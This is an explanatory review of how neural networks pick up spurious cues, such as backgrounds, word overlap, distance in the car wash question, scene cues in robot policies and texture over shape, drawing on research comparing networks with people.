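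More varied training data has reduced the old failure but not removed it. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022), worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training and 80.7% when the training set also included altered copies of the images, though average accuracy fell by about three points. Bersch and colleagues included CLIP in their tests, a model that learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of categories. Its accuracy declined with distance, as the other models' did.

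There is less evidence about vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested several on counterintuitive images. Most scored about 30% on questions about the colour of objects, which suggests that they were answering partly from what is normally true. However, the models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since replaced.

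*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that large vision-language models may rely on an object's usual surroundings even when the object is absent. It adds that most evaluations only count total errors, without checking whether the background caused them. It is therefore unclear whether the best models of late 2026 still do this. Their higher general scores do not settle the question, just as a score of 97.3% did not settle it for Waterbirds.

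### Negation and word overlap

The classic demonstrations in text use a task called natural language inference. The network takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Paid workers wrote many of the examples, and they often wrote contradictions with words such as "no", "never" or "nobody", so those words became a cue for contradiction.

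Sagawa and colleagues tested BERT, a leading language network of 2018, on MultiNLI, a large collection of these examples. They grouped the examples by the right answer and by whether a negation word was present. BERT scored 82.5% on average but 65.7% in its worst group. The negation cue came from how people wrote the examples, unlike the water behind the waterbirds.

Other researchers removed part of the problem to see whether accuracy would fall. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) reviews several studies in which networks did well on incomplete questions that a person could only guess at. In another study it describes, networks could still find the right answer in a reading test after the researchers scrambled the words.

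McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were relying on overlap between two sentences to judge whether the second follows from the first. They proposed three rules a network might have learned. Under the simplest, the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. This often works, but "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer thanked the judge". Under the second rule, any unbroken run of words from the first sentence follows from it, so "the judge near the lawyer slept" would imply "the lawyer slept". Under the third, any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence follows from it, so "if the judge slept, the lawyer left" would imply "the judge slept".

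Their test set, HANS, contains many pairs for which these rules give the wrong answer. Networks trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very badly on it. *UNMASK* (2026) ran the same test on a small version of BERT, which scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS, where guessing gives about 50%. On the pairs in which the sentences shared words but one did not follow from the other, it scored 9.5%. A score so far below chance means that the network was treating shared words as a sign that one sentence followed from the other.

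### Wording in newer language models

Although *UNMASK* is recent, its figures are for BERT, an older model, so they don't measure today's language models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether word overlap affects newer ones. They gave each model a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared many of its words but meant something else. Then they checked which two of the three had the most similar internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from a text.

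Models built to compare meanings were almost perfect when the third sentence differed only in a name. They struggled when it differed in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom, so a reversed sentence like the one about the judge and the lawyer can still cause them trouble. These tests measured internal representations, and a model that struggled on them might still answer a question about the two sentences correctly.

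*MGAL* (2026) reports a similar tendency in models' answers. When neighbouring sentences in a long text discussed similar things, models filling gaps in the text tended to rely too much on repeated names, overlapping phrases and connecting words such as "however". This evidence is fairly weak, because the researchers had two other language models work out the reasons for the errors and did not test whether changing the connecting words changed the answers.

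In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took yes-or-no questions about cause and effect and replaced nouns such as "smoking" and "cancer" with placeholders such as X1 and X2, keeping the numbers and logic the same. On questions about what would happen if someone intervened to change a variable, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%. Nine much larger models still lost 6.7 points on average. The drop was largest on familiar subjects, reaching 21.3 points for questions about vaccines in the small models.

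Placeholders might simply make a question harder to follow. Yu and Zhou reply that accuracy didn't fall on questions that only asked about observed patterns. But the small models already scored only about 51% on those, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen. The differences between subjects are better evidence that the models were getting answers from familiar words. The larger models also had to answer in one word without writing out any reasoning, which is not how people normally use them on such problems.

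### The car wash

In February 2026, many people on social media asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The models were following a cue, the short distance, that works for most errands but not for this one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how the distance cue and the purpose of the trip combined. They asked seven models about trips to a car wash and to a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the preference for walking declined smoothly as the distance grew. The curve for the car wash had much the same shape but was shifted towards driving. Driving is the right answer at every distance for the car wash, because the car has to be there, but six of the seven models switched from walking to driving only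 between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. In those six, the need for the car added to the preference for driving, but short distances outweighed it.

The seventh model answered correctly at every distance, but its curve had the same shape. It was less likely to recommend walking in general, even for a coffee trip. To catch this kind of lucky success, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed by a small edit. An unstated requirement ruled out the easy option in only one version of each pair. In the other version, for example, someone might be going to the car wash only to buy a gift card. They tested ten models and asked people to judge the same questions.

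| | Chose the demanding option when it was necessary | Chose it when it was unnecessary | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |

*Four of the ten models, as they stood in July 2026. Differences calculated before rounding.*

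The best model matched the people, whose score is slightly inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the people largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but nearly a fifth of the time it acted on one that wasn't there. It would have ranked at the top if the test had included only questions with a real requirement.

The original failure still occurs. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time on average when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92% or more for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they correctly recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

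### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

The clearest recent cases of networks acting on a background come from robots. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models on pairs of tasks in which something in the scene always matched the instruction. In one simulation, the instruction told the robot whether to put a block on the left or the right, but the background was always brown when the answer was left and white when it was right. A model could do equally well in training by ignoring the instruction and using the background.

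For the test, they crossed the pairs, so that the instruction to go left came with the white background. They defined the shortcut rate as the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempted the task originally paired with the scene instead of the instructed one. The success rate and the shortcut rate need not add up to 100%, because the robot can also fail without attempting the wrong task.

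| Cue and model | Success on familiar pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulated), π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Camera angle (simulated), SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Background colour (simulated), π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Background colour (simulated), SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot), SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Cup colour (real robot), SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
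| Cup colour and towel (real robot), SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Cup colour and towel (real robot), SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

*Results with ordinary training. The camera-angle rows are for the largest difference in angle. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an earlier vision-language model inside it.*

With a purple cup and a blue towel on the table, the real robot running SmolVLA-V1 went left every time, whatever the instruction. When the cup colour was the only cue, it mostly did as instructed. The results for π0 in simulation are just as extreme. SmolVLA never took the shortcut in simulation, but it succeeded in at most a tenth of the crossed trials, so a shortcut rate of zero does not mean a robot can handle a new combination. The real-robot figures come from one trained network per row and 40 crossed trials, and every experiment used only two tasks. A robot trained on hundreds of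 tasks in the same room would need the instruction more to tell them apart.

All the models in a given experiment learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine which cue they followed. General ability did not determine it either. Gerigk and colleagues built a version of SmolVLA around the vision-language model with the best average benchmark scores of those they tried, and it often used the shortcut. Changing the training method removed the shortcut in most of their experiments.

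They argue that more data helps only if it adds the missing variation. Another thousand demonstrations with the purple cup, the blue towel and the instruction to go left would not teach the robot to use the instruction, but a few in which the purple cup goes to the right might.

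## Do networks go by texture and people by shape?

The risk of relying on an object's texture is less obvious than the risk of relying on its background, because texture is part of the object. A network that recognises elephants by their skin will usually be right, but it might fail on a bronze statue of an elephant that a child would recognise at once.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that networks rely on texture to recognize objects, while people rely on shape. ImageNet is a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, scan a picture with small filters and combine the results over many layers. Many researchers had assumed that these layers assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. A paper with almost the opposite title appeared in 2025, and researchers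 still disagree.

### The cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested silhouettes and outline drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so this result did not show that they ignored shape. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs, in which shape and texture matched different objects.

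They collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten in each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock. They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For an animal, this was typically a close-up of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for those they used pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all four networks they were testing classified correctly.

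A style transfer algorithm then redrew the objects using the local patterns of the texture images, while roughly preserving the objects' contours. This produced 1,280 images, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excluded images whose shape and texture categories matched.

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing. They then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers asked them which object they saw and told them no answer was right or wrong. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers translated the networks' 1,000 categories into the same 16.

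The shape share is the number of answers that matched the shape divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used CNN. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50's top answer for a cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Telling people to go by shape barely changed their answers, which suggests that they were already doing that. People told to ignore shape and report the texture still often chose the shape.

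### Training on restyled images

The researchers then tested whether ResNet-50 could learn to use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the label but shape still did. Training ResNet-50 on these pictures raised its shape share on the conflict images from 22% to 81%.

They also trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches of a picture and cannot use the patches' arrangement. The smallest patches were nine pixels wide, far too small to contain the outline of a car.

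| Network and training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on restyled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50, restyled | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, restyled | 10.9% | 10.0% |

*An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.*

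A network can evidently classify ordinary photographs fairly well from only tiny patches. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that ImageNet-trained networks might be taking this shortcut because they had little need to learn anything else. ResNet-50 classified ordinary pictures well after training on restyled ones, but mostly failed at the reverse.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, obtained even higher shape shares without repainting any pictures. They began a network's training with blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless pictures, then gradually increased the sharpness, contrast and colour, roughly as human sight develops from birth to the age of 25. The version of ResNet-50 most inclined to shape had a shape share of 90% or 94%, depending on the training photographs.

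They also found that a high shape share can mislead. In another test, networks had to name abstract shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes, which people spot easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape 9% of the time. One trained on restyled pictures managed only 14%, even though that training had greatly raised its shape share. The network with the infant-like training reached 36%. A network can thus learn to disregard texture in restyled pictures without becoming good at recognising overall shape.

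### Objections to the conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the conflict images and the answer screen biased networks towards texture and people towards shape.

The texture images also carried colour and local shape. A picture of many clocks contains dials and round outlines, so a network that answers "clock" may have recognised small clocks instead of a surface pattern. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people also had trouble reading the textures. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, people's agreement about what they saw was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People's very high share of shape answers may therefore be partly due to textures they couldn't identify.

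The shape share also doesn't show how often an answer matches neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose from all 1,000 categories, the networks on average named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already measured how much this matters. They turned the background white and left the network unchanged. ResNet-50's shape share rose from 21% to 66%, and shrinking the object to half its size raised it to 88%. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise reports that every model tested moved towards shape as the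 background texture faded. (Why large image areas attract a network is a matter for the section on how learners settle on a cue.)

Geirhos and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In a control experiment, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette discards the contours inside an object, so the control also removed some of the shape. Either way, the 22% figure describes ResNet-50's answers to one set of pictures, and a modest change to those pictures can reverse the result.

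Burgert and colleagues note that the icons people clicked on were simple silhouettes, which may have biased people towards shape. The control with different instructions doesn't rule this out, because it used the same icons.

### What happens when one cue is missing?

Burgert and colleagues proposed a different test, cue suppression. They weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than setting two cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence.

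They cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt the object's overall shape. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, meaning smaller parts such as a wheel or an ear. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and suppressed colour by making the picture grey. The twenty participants each saw only one version of each photograph and chose from a list of words instead of icons.

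| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

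*Accuracy with the cue suppressed, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.*

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact, so a network that relied only on texture should have kept more of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. Without local shape, the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% of its accuracy when trained with a modern method, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN, kept 65%. But EfficientNet, another later network, did slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, came closest to people.

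The test did not suppress shape and texture equally, so the comparison between them is less clean than it looks in the table. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in a sample of photographs, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. A network might do worse on the smoothed photographs if smoothing removed more of the texture. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. Some modern training methods remove patches from the training pictures, which may prepare networks for such disruption.

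The scoring rule made a smaller difference. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer only if its confidence exceeded 50%. When they accepted its best guess regardless of confidence, the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, still far below its figure for texture.

The results also fit the original claim better than the paper's title implies. Geirhos and colleagues had argued that texture matters more to CNNs than *global* shape. Removing only half of the texture lowered the standard ResNet-50's accuracy slightly more than removing global shape did. The large loss came from disrupting local shape, which the original claim did not address.

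### A reply with squares and circles

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kayyam (2026) argues that CNNs are biased towards texture. Kayyam criticises the original conflict images for their textured backgrounds and the suppression test for not fully removing each cue. In the full paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam adds that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape.

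Kayyam's experiment used pictures, 28 pixels wide, of squares and circles. Squares always had a striped texture and circles a dotted one, so either shape or texture was enough to solve the task in training. Kayyam varied the objects' size and position so that networks couldn't use location as a shortcut. Small networks were trained on 5,000 pictures and tested on 2,000, with results averaged over ten training runs per network.

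In one of the four tests, shape and texture agreed, and accuracy was nearly perfect. In another, Kayyam swapped the textures, and accuracy collapsed because the networks followed the texture. The other two tests presented one cue without the other, and the networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone. On these pictures, the conflict test and the suppression test both showed that the networks relied more on texture than on shape.

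This is good evidence that networks can learn texture and neglect an equally predictive shape. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on ImageNet, which have to tell apart 1,000 categories and cannot solve the task with one pair of patterns. The texture-only pictures also had texture across the whole image, so they showed more of that cue than the networks had seen in training. No people did the task. (The next section covers experiments that teach people and networks the same new objects.)

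Kayyam attributes the bias to the design of CNNs, whose small filters favour local detail, and argues that more data will not remove it. But the experiment also included a network without such filters, and it too did better with texture alone. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that CNNs trained on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised ResNet-50's share of shape-based choices from 22% to 81% by changing only its training pictures. The design may make texture easier to learn, but it does not prevent a network from using shape. Kayyam answers that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. Networks trained on restyled pictures did poorly on hidden shapes, which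 gives that answer some support.

### Objects with shading

Most conflict images lack shading and the shadows that one part of an object casts on another, because these are hard to separate from texture in a photograph. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) rendered 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, each from 12 angles. They covered every view with each of 100 textures, once with the shading and once without, and kept the background black so that the texture appeared only on the object.

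Across five networks, the average shape share was 56% without shading and 70% with it. Even without shading, four of the five matched the shape more often than the texture. Adding restyled pictures to ResNet-50's training raised its shape share only from 56% to 58% without shading and from 69% to 72% with it. This network trained on ordinary photographs as well as restyled pictures, unlike the one whose shape share Geirhos and colleagues raised to 81%, so the two results are not exactly comparable.

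People had to name the shape in one block of trials and the texture in another. Without shading, they named the shape correctly 87% of the time and the texture 56% of the time. With shading, their shape accuracy was 92%. These figures are not shape shares, because the networks just gave an answer for each image, which the researchers compared with both its shape and its texture.

Cutler and colleagues argue that the difference in tasks cannot explain why people were better at recognising shape. Without shading, the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture only about 61% of the time, so they would have scored well below 87% even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer. This shows that people were better at naming the shapes in these pictures, but not which cue they would have followed without instructions. People pressed keys instead of clicking on silhouettes,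 so icons cannot explain their advantage with shape here.

The researchers also retrained only the final layer of ViT, a network that compares distant parts of a picture. This changes how the network weighs the information it has already extracted, without letting it extract anything new. ViT's accuracy at naming the shapes of shaded objects rose from 62% to 97.7%. Much of the information about shape was evidently already in the network but had too little influence on the answer. The test included the same 100 object models as the retraining, though, so the result may not extend to other objects.

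### Preference and dependence

A conflict test measures preference, meaning which of two cues determines the answer when they disagree. A suppression test measures dependence, meaning how much accuracy a learner loses when one cue is weak or missing. A learner can strongly prefer a cue and still lose little accuracy without it.

Suppose a network gives each category 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches, then chooses the category with the most points. A cat with elephant skin scores 3 for elephant and 2 for cat, so the network answers "elephant". It follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape share is 0%. If we remove the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, cat scores 2 and every other category scores 0, so the network still answers "cat". The network therefore loses no accuracy without texture, even though it always follows texture when the two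 cues conflict.

The human results show the same separation. In the original experiment, people chose shape over texture about 96% of the time. In the suppression test, they lost only 3.5% of their accuracy when the overall shape was scrambled, hardly more than they lost without texture. They lost so little because ordinary photographs contain several cues that point to the same answer, and people manage well with whatever is left. The suppression figures alone would therefore not show that people prefer global shape.

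A network can prefer texture without needing it, so ResNet-50's low shape share is consistent with its good accuracy on smoothed photographs. Kayyam's two tests could agree because either cue was sufficient in training. A network that had learned the stripes and dots didn't have to learn the outlines, so it both preferred texture and depended on it.

Kim and colleagues instead made cleaner pictures that presented each cue by itself, and scored how highly a network ranked the correct label. On this measure ResNet-50's texture share was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the old conflict images. This shows that the network could recognize both cues about equally well when each was clear, but not which cue it would follow when the two conflicted. Kim and colleagues had also chosen the categories for their distinctive shapes or textures.

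The evidence supports a narrower version of the original claim. On the same conflict images, the networks of that period followed texture much more often than people did. Disrupting local shape also hurt their performance more than it hurt people's, so they relied more on small details of one kind or another. The evidence does not support the broader claims that CNNs ignore shape or that their design makes a preference for texture unavoidable. No single figure describes how strong the preference is, since whitening the background was enough to reverse it.

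### Is texture a spurious cue?

Under the definition used here, texture is spurious only if it stops predicting the right answer where the network is used. It still predicts the right answer in new photographs like those in ImageNet, on which the BagNet limited to patches nine pixels wide reached 70% accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that, among 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to make better use of both shape and texture.

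For some tasks, texture nearly defines the category. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, perhaps because a field or a housing estate has a characteristic pattern but no fixed outline. Some ImageNet categories also require texture to tell apart, such as the silky terrier and the soft-coated wheaten terrier. Cutler and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason networks go by texture more than people do, since the experiments with people used only broad categories.

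Texture becomes spurious if the target setting includes paintings, toys or statues, whose surfaces don't indicate what they represent. The drop from 92.9% to 16.4% on restyled photographs shows how badly a network can do in such a setting, although those pictures are also unfamiliar in other ways. The cat with elephant skin, by contrast, has no correct label, as Geirhos and colleagues told people, so "elephant" is a mistake only if the designer wanted the network to go by shape.

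Bad weather and poor cameras cause a different problem. An elephant in fog still has elephant skin, so the texture is still linked to the animal, but the picture no longer shows it clearly. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that shape is a more robust cue under such conditions. Training on ordinary and restyled pictures together reduced ResNet-50's errors on distorted photographs from 76.7 to 69.3 on a standard index. But training on restyled pictures alone, which produced the shape share of 81%, gave an index of 77.3. Burgert and colleagues also cite work suggesting that restyled pictures can make a network more robust whether or not it comes to rely more on shape.

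## Given the same examples, do people and networks pick the same cue?

The people and networks in the texture experiments had already learned about cats and elephants from very different material. When they rely on different cues, the cause might be what they learned from or how they learn. Researchers can narrow this down by inventing objects new to both, teaching both the same categories, and checking which cue each learned.

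### Five invented categories

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) made figures of five bars, each figure built from 30 to 55 small coloured patches on a white background. Each of five categories had its own arrangement of bars, which the researchers call its shape. The number, size and position of the patches varied between pictures, so nobody could succeed by memorising a few of them.

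Every category also had a second cue, which differed between four experiments. In one, a patch of a certain colour always appeared in a certain place. In another, one of the five bars always had a certain colour. The other two used the average size of the patches and the colour of the whole figure.

Twenty-five people, recruited online, took part in each version of each experiment. They saw a picture for one second, chose one of five categories and found out whether they were right. They did this 300 times, with a test after every 60 pictures. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

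The network was ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained it further on 2,000 of the new pictures until it classified almost all of them correctly. They also built a statistical model with no preferences, which counted how often each cue appeared with each category. This model shows how much an unbiased learner could get from the examples.

The tests used new pictures of four types. The shape and the second cue matched the same category in "both" pictures and different categories in "conflict" pictures. "Shape only" pictures had a familiar shape without a useful second cue, and "non-shape only" pictures had the second cue but with the bars scattered at random. Identifying which cue a learner is using takes the pattern of its answers across all four types, because no single type is enough.

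| What the learner uses | Both | Conflict | Shape only | Non-shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | High | High | High | Low |
| The second cue | High | Low | Low | High |
| Both cues | High | Medium | High | High |
| Neither | Low | Low | Low | Low |

*Expected accuracy. The researchers scored conflict pictures by shape, so a low score there can mean that the learner followed the second cue.*

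### People kept to shape and the network did not

In the first version of each experiment, both cues were present in every training picture and predicted the category perfectly. The statistical model learned both. The network learned something about shape in three of the four experiments, but when the cues conflicted it favoured the other cue.

People did the opposite, except when the second cue was the colour of the whole figure. With the other three cues, they did about as well on conflict pictures as on pictures where the cues agreed. When only the second cue was available, they averaged 20% to 24%, so they had learned nothing about it.

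In the second version, the researchers made shape the worse cue. Only 80% of the training pictures had a meaningful shape, while all of them still had the other cue. A person who went by shape and guessed at the rest would be right 84% of the time in training, compared with 100% for someone who used the other cue. People still went by shape, and their accuracy on the better cue alone averaged between 18% and 24%. The network instead relied almost entirely on the better cue, and its accuracy on shape alone was close to chance in most of the experiments.

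Nobody switched cues during training. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people stayed with a cue as long as it worked well enough, and being right 84% of the time may have been enough.

To test whether a network could learn the human habit of using shape beforehand, the researchers repeated the work with a ResNet-50 trained on the restyled ImageNet pictures. That training had made it much more inclined to use shape. It used shape more than the ordinary version did, but it still followed the other cue when that cue predicted better. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers, so that training on the new figures could change only the last one.

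The frozen network is a less exact stand-in for a person with a habit than it seems, because the researchers replaced its last layer to teach it new categories. Freezing the earlier layers preserved what the network could extract from a picture, but replacing the last layer removed any habit of favouring some of that information. The result still shows that making shape easier for a network to extract is not enough to make the network prefer shape.

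People also had less practice than the network. They saw 300 pictures for a second each, while the network went through its 2,000 pictures repeatedly. Malhotra and colleagues concede that with much more training some people might have switched to a better cue, such as patch size. But they argue that people would still be learning differently from the models, because neither model starts with shape and switches later.

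### When colour competes with shape

People could use the colour of the whole figure. When colour and shape were equally good cues, 12 people relied mainly on shape, 13 relied mainly on colour, and almost nobody used both. This split did not show in the average scores, which looked as if everyone used a bit of both. When colour was the better cue, 7 people relied mainly on shape and 18 on colour.

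That shift suggests people do respond to how well a cue predicts, provided they can use it easily. But the two versions had different participants, with only 25 in each, so a change of five could easily be chance.

Networks with the same design, trained on the same examples, can also come to rely on different cues. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used photographs of objects from experiments on children to test whether networks matched objects by shape or by colour. The networks generally preferred shape, choosing it 68% of the time with these photographs and 97% with a set collected from the web. But the strength of this preference varied widely between networks that differed only in the random numbers they started from, even though they classified ordinary photographs about equally well.

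### When there is no shape to follow

People might have missed the patches and bars only because shape distracted them. To test this, Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape by scattering the bars in every training picture, so the second cue was the only way to tell the categories apart. New participants, ten for each cue, saw 500 training pictures.

| Only cue available | People | People told the cue | Network |
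|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% | Not tested | High |
| Average patch size | 52.4% | Above chance | High |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% | Chance | High |
| Place and colour of one patch | 17.5% | Chance | High |

*Accuracy on new pictures. Chance is 20%.*

So shape was not the whole problem. Poor eyesight did not explain it either, since people in a pilot study could remember where a highlighted patch had been and point to the spot to within about a quarter of the patch's width.

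In the follow-up, the researchers told another three groups which kind of cue to look for and showed them examples with it highlighted. They also showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. People still failed to learn the two local cues. Even someone who knows that one bar's colour matters has to hold five colours in mind, compare them with the colours in earlier pictures of the same category, and eliminate the ones that don't recur, for five categories at once. Malhotra and colleagues think this exceeds what people can keep in visual memory. That is the likeliest explanation, but they did not measure anyone's memory.

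### Where the preference for shape comes from

Limited memory explains why people failed on the bars and patches. It doesn't explain why they chose shape over patch size, because some of them could learn patch size when it was the only cue. Their preference for shape looks more like a habit, and studies of children suggest that it is largely learned.

In the standard task, an experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, calls it a "dax", and asks which of several other objects is also a dax. From about the age of two, English-speaking children tend to choose the one with the same shape, even if its colour or texture is different. *Beyond modeling abstractions* describes a study that followed children over time and found that their attention to shape grew with the number of nouns they knew. According to *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children’s Exploration of Solid Objects*, most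 of the words children learn early, such as "ball" and "spoon", each refer to solid things that are similar in shape. A child who learns these words also learns that shape is a good guide to names.

Training can lead children to extend names by shape earlier than they otherwise would. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) had 17-month-olds play repeatedly with unfamiliar objects that were named by shape. The children began to extend new names by shape, and they also learned new object names faster.

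Training can also instil a different habit. Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, taught twelve 17-month-olds names that depended on what an object did. For example, the two objects called "kivs" differed in shape and colour, but both could cut Play-Doh. After seven weekly sessions, these infants extended names by function, even to objects they had not seen in training. Twelve others, who had played with the same objects without hearing names or seeing demonstrations, did not. The researchers conclude that infants normally rely on shape because it is easier to perceive. Shape is visible at a glance, while someone has to demonstrate a function. In other words, shape has higher availability. With only twelve infants in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the study shows that a preference for shape is not inevitable.

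The preference for shape also varies between cultures. In *The origins of the shape bias*, Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues compared people in the United States with the Tsimane’, an indigenous farming people of the Bolivian Amazon. American children and adults tended to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, but Tsimane’ children and adults did not. The Tsimane’ did avoid objects that had nothing in common with the named one, so they evidently understood the task. The researchers suggest this is because Americans grow up with far more manufactured objects, such as cups and pens, whose shape depends on their use while their colour and material vary. Plants and foods are often easier to tell apart by colour or material.

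This comparison is imperfect because the American adults saw photographs online while the Tsimane’ handled real objects, and because each person answered only one question. But the children in both places handled real objects and showed the same difference. Malhotra and colleagues' finding that participants ignored the better cue may therefore not hold for people everywhere.

Networks, like people, can acquire some preference for shape from past examples. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* tested networks on invented shapes filled with unfamiliar textures. Three networks trained on photographs matched the objects by shape more often than untrained networks of the same design. The clearer difference is that the adults kept their shape preference when the evidence favoured another cue, while the networks lost theirs.

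### Limits that block shortcuts and valid cues

Both people and the network relied on one cue, whereas the statistical model used two. People kept to shape because of old habits and limited working memory, while the network's choice of cue depended on the new training pictures.

This can protect people from some shortcuts. Malhotra and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks classified images by a single telltale pixel. A person could hardly learn such a rule, so removing the pixel would not affect them. If the coloured patch in the invented figures had appeared only because of how someone collected the pictures, people would have been right to ignore it, and the network would have failed on pictures without it.

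People ignored the patch because it was hard to use, not because they judged it unreliable. They would have ignored it even if it had been the only cue that held everywhere, because their limits keep them from using valid and spurious cues alike. In the experiments with a better cue than shape, this lowered their training accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. When there was no shape and the cue was local, they learned nothing.

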